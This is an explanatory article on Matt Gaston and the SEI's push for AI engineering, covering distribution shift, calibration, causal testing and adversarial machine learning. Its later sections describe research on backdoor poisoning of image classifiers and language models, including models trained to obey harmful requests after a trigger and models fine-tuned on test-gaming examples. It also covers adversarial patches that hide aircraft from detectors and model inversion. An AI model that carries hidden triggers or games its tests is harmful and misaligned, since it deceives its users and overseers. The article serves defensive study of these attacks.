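# Matt Gaston on robust and secure AI for defense and national security

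## Gaston's case for an engineering discipline for AI

Matt Gaston is a computer scientist who directs the AI Division of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that works mainly for the US Department of Defense. Since 2019 he has publicly argued that national security needs an engineering discipline for artificial intelligence. His main concern is machine learning, in which a program learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such systems can fail when conditions change, and an adversary can attack them through their data, inputs and outputs. The SEI calls the remedy AI engineering, which means building and maintaining AI systems with methods that other teams can repeat and test.

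Gaston came to the subject from intelligence work. *Matt Gaston, Ph.D*, a biography from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), lists service in the US Air Force and ten years at the National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals intelligence. He was technical director of the agency's Advanced Analysis Laboratory and later research director at Viz, a business area of the defense contractor General Dynamics, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021). He joined the SEI in 2011 and later ran its Emerging Technology Center, which applied new software technologies to defense missions. In July 2021 the SEI named him director of its new AI Division. Capital Factory's *Matt Gaston*, a speaker page for a 2026 event, still lists him in that role. His public record on AI engineering is small (a conference conversation,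 a set of slides, a white paper with seven co-authors, and a few webcasts and podcasts), and his SEI colleagues use much of the same material.

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research and development center, which means the government pays for it over the long term and an outside body, here the university, runs it. The Department of Defense set it up in 1984 "to bring engineering discipline to the creation and acquisition of software," in the words of its director, Paul Nielsen. The SEI also serves other public agencies and private businesses.

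### From craft to discipline

In 2019 Gaston spoke alongside Fletcher Previn, then IBM's chief information officer, at TechNet Cyber, a conference of the military communications association AFCEA. He said building a deep learning system was "very much a craft right now, almost a black art." Deep learning is machine learning with large neural networks, programs that pass their input through many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. According to AFCEA's *The Dark Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Gaston also asked for a professional discipline of AI engineering, and for AI to be adopted "in a smart way where you know where the vulnerabilities of it are" and where the system might fail.

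"Craft" is a fair word for the complaint, because a good craftsman can make something that works without knowing what load will break it, and the next craftsman may not be able to reproduce it. In the same conversation, Gaston said that the United States should match rival states' investments in AI, so he was not asking anyone to slow down. He presented engineering as an advantage in that competition. He also suggested testing machine learning systems by attacking them.

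### How machine learning differs from ordinary software

The 2019 remarks assert a need but give little explanation for it. Gaston (2021) gives a reason in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, slides for a November workshop at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, another defense research center. One slide contrasts four properties of traditional software with four of machine learning. The pairs are terse, so each is explained here using an imaginary system that warns a harbor of hostile boats.

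Traditional software follows explicit instructions, while machine learning systems learn their behavior from data or experience. A programmer might write a rule that sounds an alarm for any boat within 500 meters moving faster than 20 knots. With machine learning, instead of writing a rule, developers train the system on recordings labeled "hostile" or "harmless" so that it learns to distinguish them. If most of the hostile boats in the recordings happened to come at dusk, the system may learn to treat dusk as a sign of hostility.

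Gaston also calls traditional software analytical and machine learning empirical. An engineer can read the written rule and work out what it will do at 19 knots and at 21. The engineer has to test the trained version on recordings not used in training and count how many it gets right. Suppose it gets 950 out of 1,000 right, or 95 percent. That figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 points either way, and it holds only for boats, water and weather like those in the recordings.

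Traditional software is also "reducible and decomposable", while machine learning is opaque. When the written rule gives false alarms, an engineer may trace them to the routine that computes speed and repair it without changing the rest of the program. A neural network that mistakes ferries for attackers has no separate routine for ferries that an engineer could repair. The usual fix is to add pictures of ferries to the training data and train again, which changes weights throughout the network and can introduce errors in cases it previously got right.

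The last pair contrasts deterministic with unpredictable. Given the same readings, the written rule sounds the same alarm, and anyone who has read the rule can tell in advance which alarm it will be. Nobody can predict as confidently how the network will respond to a type of boat that wasn't in its recordings.

This last contrast is the loosest of the four, because the two words are not opposites. A trained network whose weights no longer change is normally deterministic, meaning that it gives the same answer to the same input every time, but people cannot predict its answer to an input they have not tried. Chatbots are usually an exception, since they pick their words partly at random. Ordinary programs can also behave differently from run to run when several processes compete for the same memory. *Tailorable Risk Informed AI Test Evaluation Strategy* (Lanus, 2025) lists non-determinism,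 implicit requirements and the adequacy of tests as separate differences between testing AI and testing traditional software, whereas Gaston's slide combines them. The last two differences would remain even if every network were deterministic. Nobody has written down what a hostile boat looks like, so there is no written description to check the network against, and it is hard to say how many recordings would be enough to test it.

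The contrast is best read as the SEI's common position rather than Gaston's alone. Rachel Dzombak, then the digital transformation lead in Gaston's division, had shown the same table a month earlier in *AI Engineering* (Dzombak, 2021).

In his slides, Gaston draws the practical conclusion that accuracy is a poor summary of a system's worth. His example is image segmentation, in which a program assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or person. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the program gets right. Intersection over union takes one class at a time and divides the area where the program's answer and the truth overlap by the area that the two cover together. If a pedestrian fills 1 percent of the picture and the program labels the pedestrian as road but everything else correctly, pixel accuracy is 99 percent, while intersection over union for pedestrians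 is zero. Gaston also lists other quantities that a buyer would have to trade against accuracy, including robustness, the cost of training and running the model, resilience to threats, and how far people can interpret the result. He then shows a widely used diagram of how a machine learning model gets from data to daily use, and on five consecutive slides he asks where test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are in this process. These are the defense community's checks that a system meets its specification and serves its mission.

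### The 74 incidents

Gaston cited the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, as evidence that AI systems go wrong. His slide gives a total of 74 incidents and credits the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose classification sorts failures into three kinds.

A failure of specification is one in which the system's behavior did not match what its designer or operator really wanted. In the harbor, that might be an alarm tuned never to miss a boat, which therefore rings all day until the crew stops listening. In a failure of robustness the system acted unsafely because of its surroundings, a change in them, or the inputs it received; fog would do it. A failure of assurance means that people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it ran, as when the crew has no way to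 see that a camera has gone blind. (Assurance has a wider sense in most of the defense literature, where it means the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system.)

The 74 cases show that such failures happen outside the laboratory, and they are useful for finding kinds of failure that a test plan has left out. They cannot give a failure rate, because the slide does not show how many AI systems were running or for how long. It does not divide the 74 among the three kinds, so nobody can tell from it whether robustness is a common problem or a rare one. Public reports are also a skewed sample, covering many consumer products but very few classified military systems, which are the ones Gaston's sponsors care about.

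A further difficulty for the argument is that the three kinds would fit the failures of ordinary software just as well. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about forty seconds after launch because guidance code from the older Ariane 4 could not hold a number produced by the new rocket's greater horizontal speed. This was a failure of robustness in fully explicit, deterministic code. Without a matching list for conventional software, a list of AI incidents cannot show whether machine learning fails more often, or in ways that existing engineering could not have caught.

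The SEI has also used a weaker figure to explain why AI engineering was needed. The Software Engineering Institute (2021) told the audience of an April webcast that, by "recent estimates", about 85 percent of AI projects never get from concept to implementation. In September, announcing a session with Dzombak and Gaston, the Software Engineering Institute (2021) asked why "most AI deployments fail." These claims differ because a project that never ships may have ended over budget cuts or bad data, and it has not failed in use. Neither webcast notice names a study, and neither figure should carry weight in an argument about safety.

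### The national initiative and its three pillars

A workshop on AI engineering for defense and national security met in October 2019, and Gaston credits it as the basis for what the SEI calls the three pillars of the field. A year later, the Software Engineering Institute (2020) announced that it would lead a national initiative in AI engineering, with funding and guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It explained that agencies were often deploying AI quickly, in forms "difficult to replicate, verify, and validate." The announcement also cited two advisory bodies. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended an effort to grow the field, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected the work to help create a framework for testing AI. When the AI Division opened in 2021, Nielsen described its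 goal much as Gaston had in 2019, as a move away from "one-time, custom-crafted solutions" toward programs that others could repeat and rely on.

Scalable AI, one of the pillars, is about managing data and models, and having the computing infrastructure to run them, at the size, speed and complexity of a mission. Human-centered AI is about systems that work with and for people, which includes understanding the setting in which a system is used and giving people the means to oversee it. The remaining pillar, robust and secure AI, is about systems that "operate reliably when faced with uncertainty or threat." Engineers often treat these two problems separately. Uncertainty can arise without an adversary, as when the weather or the boats change. A threat is someone who studies the system and picks the input it handles worst, and Gaston's slides sort attacks by whether they make the model learn,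 do or reveal the wrong thing.

At the end of June 2021, the SEI published a white paper on each pillar. Gaston and seven colleagues wrote the one on robust and secure AI. According to Edwards (2021), in *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*, the paper focuses on making AI components and whole systems more robust, designing for the security problems of modern AI, and developing processes and tools to test, evaluate and analyze AI systems. The focus on whole systems matters because a system can fail even when its model is sound, for example if a lens is dirty or an operator misreads the output. Dzombak told the press that the three papers "state the open questions we see in the field" and mark gaps where work is needed. As a research agenda, they are good evidence of what the SEI thought was missing in 2021, but they don't show that any particular practice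 works.

The testing gap persisted the next year. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) said that current methods "often rely on incomplete metrics" and that testing was done separately from the rest of development. Four of the six Software Engineering Institute (SEI) researchers who wrote it had also worked on the white paper with Gaston. The description of the SEI's 2025 podcast with Gaston, *Delivering Next-Generation AI Capabilities*, also lists test and evaluation among the topics and mentions AI's limits "in challenging operational settings."

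### A new discipline, or more software engineering?

Even if machine learning is as empirical and opaque as Gaston describes it, it may not need a discipline of its own. Gaston himself leaves a large role for existing disciplines. On the slide with the four contrasts, he calls traditional software and system engineering "critical to building reliable AI systems" before he mentions differences and gaps. On another slide, he quotes a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues as saying that "we cannot rely exclusively on previous hardware and software engineering practices," which leaves considerable room for those practices. Carnegie Mellon University likewise defines AI engineering as a combination of systems engineering, software engineering, computer science and human-centered design, all of which already existed.

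In a webcast notice, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2022) compared its work on AI engineering to what it did for software engineering in the 1980s. That precedent suggests that a craft can become a discipline when someone funds the effort, but it does not settle whether AI needs a discipline of its own. Software engineering has since absorbed the web, the smartphone and the cloud, which each fail in their own ways, and remained one field. The SEI also has a stake in the answer. It leads the federally funded initiative, and *Dr. Matt Gaston*, a biography from the intelligence trade association INSA, calls Gaston "a founder of the discipline." None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere.

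Unpredictability alone seems too weak a reason for a new discipline. Drug makers work with effects that they can measure but often cannot explain, and steelmakers test samples from a batch because they cannot deduce its strength from first principles. Both have rigorous methods for this. Machine learning is unusual because it brings such behavior into software, where engineers had been able to read the instructions. The dispute is then over how much of software engineering practice still applies. If engineers can write usable requirements for a learned component, and if familiar methods such as regression tests (running old tests again after every change) and stress tests catch most of its failures when combined with statistics, then extending software engineering is enough. The case for something new is stronger if serious failures escape these methods, either because no requirement could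 have described them or because an attacker can always find an input that the tests left out.

Officials and researchers have not settled whether AI needs its own engineering discipline. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency treats AI as software to which fundamental security practices still apply. NITRD's *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering* (2024), which reports on a June 2023 workshop of the SEI and federal agencies, keeps separate names for the two fields but gives them a single agenda. National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) holds that general advice on assurance, such as preferring machine-verified evidence to documents vetted by people, applies "in basically any future", but that some specific advice may need questioning. In April 2026, the agenda for National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) still included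 a session on how established cybersecurity principles carry over to AI, "and where adaptation is needed."

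## Failures without an attacker: changed conditions and misplaced confidence

A machine learning model can do well on its developers' tests and still fail in the field without being attacked. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *AI Systems Engineering and Reliability Technologies* describes deep neural networks as breaking down on noisy or unfamiliar inputs as well as on inputs designed to fool them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, separates the risks of the operating environment from those an adversary creates.

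Turri and colleagues discuss a system much like one in which a drone photographs the ground and a detector finds military trucks in the pictures.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

Suppose the developers photograph a training range over one summer and mark every truck in 20,000 pictures. Training adjusts the network's weights until it makes few errors on those pictures, but it doesn't favor the shape of a truck over any other clue that predicts one. If the trucks on the range nearly always stand on dirt tracks, the network may rely on the tracks. Turri and colleagues cite an image classifier that recognized cows by the grass around them. It scored well but failed when someone showed it a cow away from grass.

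The usual test, on pictures held back from training, does not catch this. Those pictures come from the same range, summer and camera, so tracks predict trucks in them too. The network may score 95 percent, and the score is correct for that range in that summer.

Then a unit takes the drone abroad. Snow may cover the tracks, the ground may be bare rock, a new camera may record heat instead of visible light, or the opponent may have bought a truck that was never on the range. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The test estimates the error rate for pictures from the range, but the unit needs the error rate for pictures taken under the new conditions. Testing on 20,000 more pictures from the range would make the first estimate more precise without measuring the second.

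A shift can make a detector's alarms less reliable even if every truck looks just as it did at home. Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 90 percent of pictures that contain a truck and on 5 percent of those that don't. If half of 1,000 test pictures contain trucks, it raises 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95 percent of its alarms are right. Over a quiet border, where 10 pictures in 1,000 contain a truck, the same detector raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 percent are right.

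Gaston's SEI colleagues Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, attribute failures to a lack of either reliability or robustness. On a natural reading, the detector's 5 percent of errors on the range are a reliability problem and the extra errors in snow are a robustness problem, and both can occur without a bug. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that car makers already have a safety standard for sensor limits that cause failures "even when all components function as designed." The standard gives some support to those who would extend existing engineering, because it covers failures of this kind.

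### What accuracy hides

The street scene in Gaston's 2021 slides, where a program missed the pedestrian, also shows that a score can mislead even when conditions stay the same. Suppose a soldier standing by a truck fills 10,000 of the 1,000,000 pixels in a drone picture. A program that labels the whole soldier as ground but every other pixel correctly has a pixel accuracy of 99 percent and an intersection over union of zero for the soldier.

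Another program finds half of the soldier and also labels 5,000 pixels of nearby ground as soldier. It too gets 10,000 pixels wrong, so its pixel accuracy is also 99 percent. But its intersection over union is 0.33, which is 5,000 pixels of overlap divided by 15,000 covered in all. Intersection over union therefore separates the program that noticed the soldier from the one that did not, which pixel accuracy fails to do. It does not protect against distribution shift, because any score computed on summer pictures is little evidence of how a program will perform in snow.

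Among the aims that compete with accuracy, Gaston also lists the mission case and the form in which the system must be deployed, which he abbreviates CSWaP, for cost, size, weight and power. He later names the Black Hornet Nano, a hand-sized reconnaissance helicopter, on a slide with figures on the growing computing demands of AI. A larger network might cope better with snow but need more power than such an aircraft's battery can supply. The slides include no method for deciding how much of one aim to give up for another.

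The six questions that Turri and colleagues put to testers go a little further. Applied to the truck detector, they come out roughly as follows:

1. What is the test for? Nobody can test every picture, so testers have to choose. Confusing two similar trucks is an error people make too, while confusing a truck with a barn suggests a deeper fault.
2. What practical obstacles will testers meet? If they cannot learn where the training pictures came from, they may never suspect the dirt tracks.
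3. What are the biggest risks? On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms can overwhelm a user with little time. In long surveillance, missed trucks are the greater worry.
4. What do the metrics mean? A confidence score, for instance, is useful only if somebody has checked it against results.
5. How do scale and complexity matter? The detector may feed a map that other units use, and the place of use will differ from the place of testing.
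6. What bias or unintended behavior might there be? Testers could compare the detector's accuracy for trucks on tracks and off them.

Turri and colleagues concede that many of these questions are not unique to AI, but argue that the answers are less definite for AI systems. A team can use the list to decide what to examine, but it doesn't include a passing score or specify how many snowy pictures would be enough.

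### When confidence stops matching results

A detector that fails in snow would do less harm if it gave low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, a talk about research in Gaston's division, Heim (2022) shows a picture of a truck that a detector labels friendly with 0.9834 confidence. Heim proposes a simple rule in which the system marks a friendly truck on the map if the confidence is 0.5 or above. Otherwise, it marks an unknown vehicle and moves the robot for a better look.

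The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Gaston's slides give much the same definition and ask for metrics closer to the conditions of use, crediting forthcoming work by Heim. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to neural networks. Testers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, for example 80 to 90 percent, and compute

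ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where the sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, and accuracy and confidence are the averages within the bin.

Suppose the truck detector makes 1,000 detections, all at 90 percent confidence. In familiar terrain, 900 are right, so accuracy is 0.9 and the ECE is |0.9 − 0.9| = 0. In new terrain, 600 are right but the confidence is still 90 percent, so the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. Under Heim's rule, all 1,000 detections would then go on the map, including the 400 wrong ones, and the robot would never take a second look.

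With verified answers from the new terrain, the unit could rescale the confidence from 90 to 60 percent. That would bring the ECE back to zero, but all 400 errors would remain. Heim's rule would work no better unless somebody raised the threshold above 0.6. Calibration makes errors easier to plan for, but it should not be confused with robustness.

The measure has other weaknesses, many of which Lane (2025) catalogs, along with 82 metrics, in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. If 60 percent of vehicles are trucks, a program that answers "truck, 60 percent" to every picture has a perfect ECE but is useless. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose a detector labels 500 trucks friendly and 500 hostile, all at 80 percent confidence, and all of the friendly labels are right but only 300 of the hostile ones are. It is right 800 times in 1,000,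 so its ECE is zero, yet two in five of its "hostile" labels are wrong. Lane describes class-wise calibration, which would expose this by checking each class separately. The measured ECE also tends to fall as the sample grows, so a unit cannot fairly compare the ECE from 10,000 pictures taken on the range with the ECE from 200 taken in the field. *What is Your Metric Telling You?* (2022), another SEI paper, argues that the common practice of checking only the model's top answer ignores many of the ways people use a classifier.

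Heim's results in 2022 were preliminary. Most object detectors gave a probability for what an object was but not for where it was, so the team trained one to also estimate the uncertainty in the edges of its bounding boxes. Uncertainty rose when objects overlapped or hid one another, and errors were more common when uncertainty was higher. A separate part of the project dealt with recognizing images from outside the training conditions.

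### Testing for causes with the AIR tool

The dirt-track failure is a confusion of correlation with cause. A group in SEI's Software Solutions Division, separate from Gaston's AI Division, built a tool called AI Robustness (AIR) to find such confusions. Testa (2024) demonstrated it on drone missions in *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health*. A military unit can launch from either of two bases, Home or Away, and wants to predict from the choice of base whether a mission will bring back its pictures. The unit's best classifier suggested that the base made little difference.

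These invented figures show how records can give that impression when it is false:

| Missions that brought back pictures | Home | Away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine missions | 560 of 800 (70%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Urgent missions | 80 of 200 (40%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| All missions | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

Away does 20 points better than the other base on both routine and urgent missions. The two bases' overall results are almost equal because Away handles most of the urgent missions, which fail more often from either base. Urgency is a confounder, something that affects both the choice of base and the outcome. Half of all missions are urgent, so the average causal effect of launching from Away is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points.

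AIR starts with data, usually the classifier's training file, and a list in which people rank the variables by which can affect which. For instance, temperature can cause ice on the wings, but not the reverse. AIR uses the data and the list to draw a graph of likely causes. It then finds two alternative sets of variables to adjust for, as the table adjusts for urgency, and calculates an average causal effect with a confidence interval for each. It compares the effect implied by the classifier with both intervals. An effect outside one interval is a reason to check some of the data, and an effect outside both indicates significant bias. In Testa's demonstration, the classifier's effect fell outside both, and AIR identified mission urgency and the sensitivity of the region as the variables to work on when retraining.

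AIR's conclusions about cause and effect depend on the ranking people supply and on whether the confounders were recorded. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust*, which announced AIR as free, open-source software, therefore goes too far in presenting it as showing whether patterns in data "are actually cause and effect." *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024), from outside the SEI, estimates how each factor in the making of an image affects a model's performance, and warns that unobserved factors can limit what such methods can estimate. For example, if every recorded snowy flight also took place under a low sun, no one can tell from the records which of the two made the detector miss trucks.

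Testa called AIR "still a work in progress," and the later announcement included a call for Defense Department partners to try it. The method is reasonable and has been demonstrated, but neither source shows whether classifiers retrained on its recommendations made fewer errors.

### Have newer and larger models fixed this?

Several recent measurements use vision-language models, which match pictures with text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *M-PFT* (2026) reports ECE on four altered versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs: newly collected photographs, sketches, artworks, and natural pictures that models often misclassify. The average error was 3.92 percentage points without further training, 3.00 with an ordinary tuning method, and 2.03 with the paper's own method. The 0.3 in the constructed case is 30 percentage points, which is far larger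 than is typical on these tests.

Overhead pictures seem harder for AI models. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model without further training identified pets with 97.1 percent accuracy and an ECE of 3.42 points. On satellite pictures, its accuracy was 63.8 percent and its ECE was 9.12 points. The satellite test is the most similar to the truck detector's task, though it does not involve finding vehicles.

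An agency would probably tune a general model on its own pictures, and the evidence on how tuning affects the reliability of the model's confidence is mixed. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, report that tuning can make confidence match accuracy less closely, especially for classes missing from the tuning data, such as the opponent's new truck. But in *M-PFT*, ordinary tuning lowered the average error. Shift can also weaken software that looks for a model's likely mistakes. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) built such a detector from ordinary ImageNet pictures and found that the approach had limits on naturally hard ones.

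Language models have a similar weakness. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that high benchmark scores do not reliably carry over to real conditions, because models exploit surface cues in the test data. Models tuned for one field tend to lose their advantage on unfamiliar cases, while general models given a few examples in the prompt hold up better.

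Size alone does not seem to help. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image models were both highly accurate and well calibrated, and Lane's review reports that a model's structure matters more for calibration than its size. This makes one of the SEI's premises outdated, since *What is Your Metric Telling You?* (2022) still treated the poor calibration of modern neural networks as an observed fact. Training on a wider range of pictures probably helps too, at least where they cover the new conditions. Pictures from the web include plenty of snow, but they may include none from a particular military heat camera.

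## Attacks on training data, inputs and outputs

The truck detector fails in snow, and an opponent can also make it fail deliberately. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defenses against them. Gaston covered it in one slide in 2021, with one example each of making a system learn the wrong thing, do the wrong thing and reveal the wrong thing.

Gaston adopted the scheme from others. His slide cites 2020 work by Nathan VanHoudnos, a machine learning researcher at the SEI, and colleagues. But *Train, but Verify*, which describes the project VanHoudnos led, refers to "the Beieler taxonomy", so the SEI team seems to have adopted it too. The name probably refers to John Beieler, whose University of Maryland biography, *John Beieler*, mentions work on vulnerabilities in AI at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

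VanHoudnos's team noted that an attacker has to break only one security policy, while the defender has to enforce all of them. Most research had dealt with one policy at a time. But some Defense Department systems are trained on sensitive data and make high-stakes decisions, so they have to both keep that data secret and resist deceptive inputs.

### Learning the wrong thing

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker needs a way to get examples into the data, which may be easy if developers collect the data from the public web. Attackers often aim to plant a backdoor, a learned behavior that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

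Gaston's example is a 2017 experiment on traffic signs by Tianyu Gu and colleagues. They put a small yellow square on pictures of stop signs, labeled them as speed limit signs and mixed them into the training data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces the result, in which the trained network classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because the test pictures have no yellow squares.

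An attacker can also poison a model and post it for others to download, as the Software Engineering Institute (2023) describes in a training script. A team that builds on that model may inherit the trigger even if its own data are clean.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a language model's training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make poisoning harder as the data grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model's text is, by more than 50.

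The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. A share of 0.1 percent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The team taught an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

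Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the safety training that commercial models go through. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest models they tested are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can even make the poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German. They then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael and kept only replies that were plain lists, so that the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other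 users. A copy trained on this mixture responded in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many of them raised the rate to 4 percent at most.

In a simplified version of their explanation, let *a* be how strongly the model ties German to the task of writing number lists, and *b* how strongly it ties German to the name Michael. The task and the name always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data determine only the sum, a + b = 1. Training usually favors simple solutions, which here means a = 1 and b = 0. The model then answers in English if Michael asks for a short story, because the task isn't a number list. The clean lists have the task without the name or the German instruction. This pushes *a* to 0 and therefore *b* to 1, so the name alone is enough to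 make the model answer in German.

The effect also appeared in a classifier of handwritten digits. The team marked 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and labeled them all as 7. The network then classified other patched digits as 7 in 9.8 percent of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5 percent.

A more worrying experiment used fine-tuning examples in which a model gamed its tests, under a prompt that asked it to do so. When these examples made up all of the fine-tuning data, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, meaning roughly that they showed harmful aims. When the examples made up a fifth of the data, 15.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. The rate did not change under an ordinary prompt.

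These results need not conflict with the finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters, because Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Souly and colleagues always matched the poisoned requests with an equal number of harmful requests that had no trigger and were answered with a refusal.

An agency that checks a purchased data set by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong. Testing the set together with the data it will be mixed with is a better check, though the tester still has to guess the trigger. Smith and Ingram recommend digitally signing models and using tools to search them for backdoors. A signature shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but not whether the training data were already poisoned. IARPA planned a program called TrojAI to warn of compromised training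 data, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA expands research on protecting AI systems from tampering*.

### Doing the wrong thing

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after training, that causes a wrong output. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, and f is the model. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the most the attacker may change any one feature, such as the brightness of a pixel.

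Tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and computes its score by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. An attacker shifts every feature by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. If the features are pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1, that is less than three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, so a model can handle random noise well and still be easy to attack.

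Many neural networks behave almost linearly over very small changes to their input. In the best-known demonstration, which the SEI's training script retells, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda. People still saw a panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon.

The attacker may instead limit the area of the change and make it as bright as necessary. Gaston's slide cites *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), by a mostly Dutch team that included a member of the defense ministry. Aircraft are hard to cover with camouflage nets, so the team designed a patch to lay on top of the aircraft. A computer pasted a random pattern onto the aircraft in 2,200 overhead pictures, then adjusted the pattern step by step until the confidence of a detector called YOLOv2 fell. It did not change the detector.

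The team tested the patches on 850 other pictures. Any patch hides part of an aircraft, so they compared each one with random noise of the same size. Average precision combines how many aircraft the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

| Patch | Share of the box around the aircraft | Average precision, random patch | Average precision, adversarial patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
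| Large, on top | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on top | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch is the most striking result because random noise of the same size had almost no effect. A person would still see the aircraft, but analysts may never look at it if the system shows them only what the detector picks out. One pattern worked on different types of aircraft. A less colorful version was much less effective, although *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (Wise and Plested, 2022) later reported patches that hide large military assets with colors that are hard to notice.

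Adhikari and colleagues had the detector's weights, which an enemy might not have. An attacker without them can send the detector many images and learn from its outputs, or design a patch on a similar detector and hope that it works on the target detector too. The team also added the patches to images digitally and never put a printed one on a real aircraft.

The standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model as they train it and add the altered pictures, correctly labeled, to the training data. The model then relies less on clues that an attacker can easily change. CSET, the Georgetown center whose classification of incidents Gaston used, has explained that hardening tends to reduce accuracy because those clues are often useful. Its example is antivirus software that becomes harder to deceive but worse at recognizing new malware.

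Suppose the linear model reports an aircraft whenever the score is above 0, aircraft score 1 on average, and it finds 98 percent of them. The attack lowers the average to 0, so the model misses about half of the altered aircraft. A hardened model that uses the outline instead of the 10,000 faint clues might find 90 percent of aircraft, whether or not they are altered. If the opponent alters a share *p* of the aircraft, the original model finds 98 − 48*p* percent, which is below 90 only when *p* is more than one in six. An agency that expects a smaller share than that would find more aircraft on average with the original model. But that average gives every aircraft equal weight, and the opponent would probably save the patches for the aircraft that matter most.

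Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of changes developers thought to include. A model trained to withstand faint changes to every pixel may still fail to detect an aircraft with a bright patch on it. The Software Engineering Institute told trainees that there were "few proven generalizable solutions", and described a race in which one group proposes a defense and another breaks it. An article in Communications of the ACM similarly predicted that defenses would slow attackers but not stop them.

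### Revealing the wrong thing

A model can also leak information about its training data, sometimes to an attacker who can only send it inputs and see the outputs. Gaston's example is a 2015 attack by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues on a facial recognition system. The attack starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the system's confidence that the image shows a particular person. Eventually the image starts to look like that person's face. According to the SEI's script, people shown such an image could match it to the right person more than 80 percent of the time.

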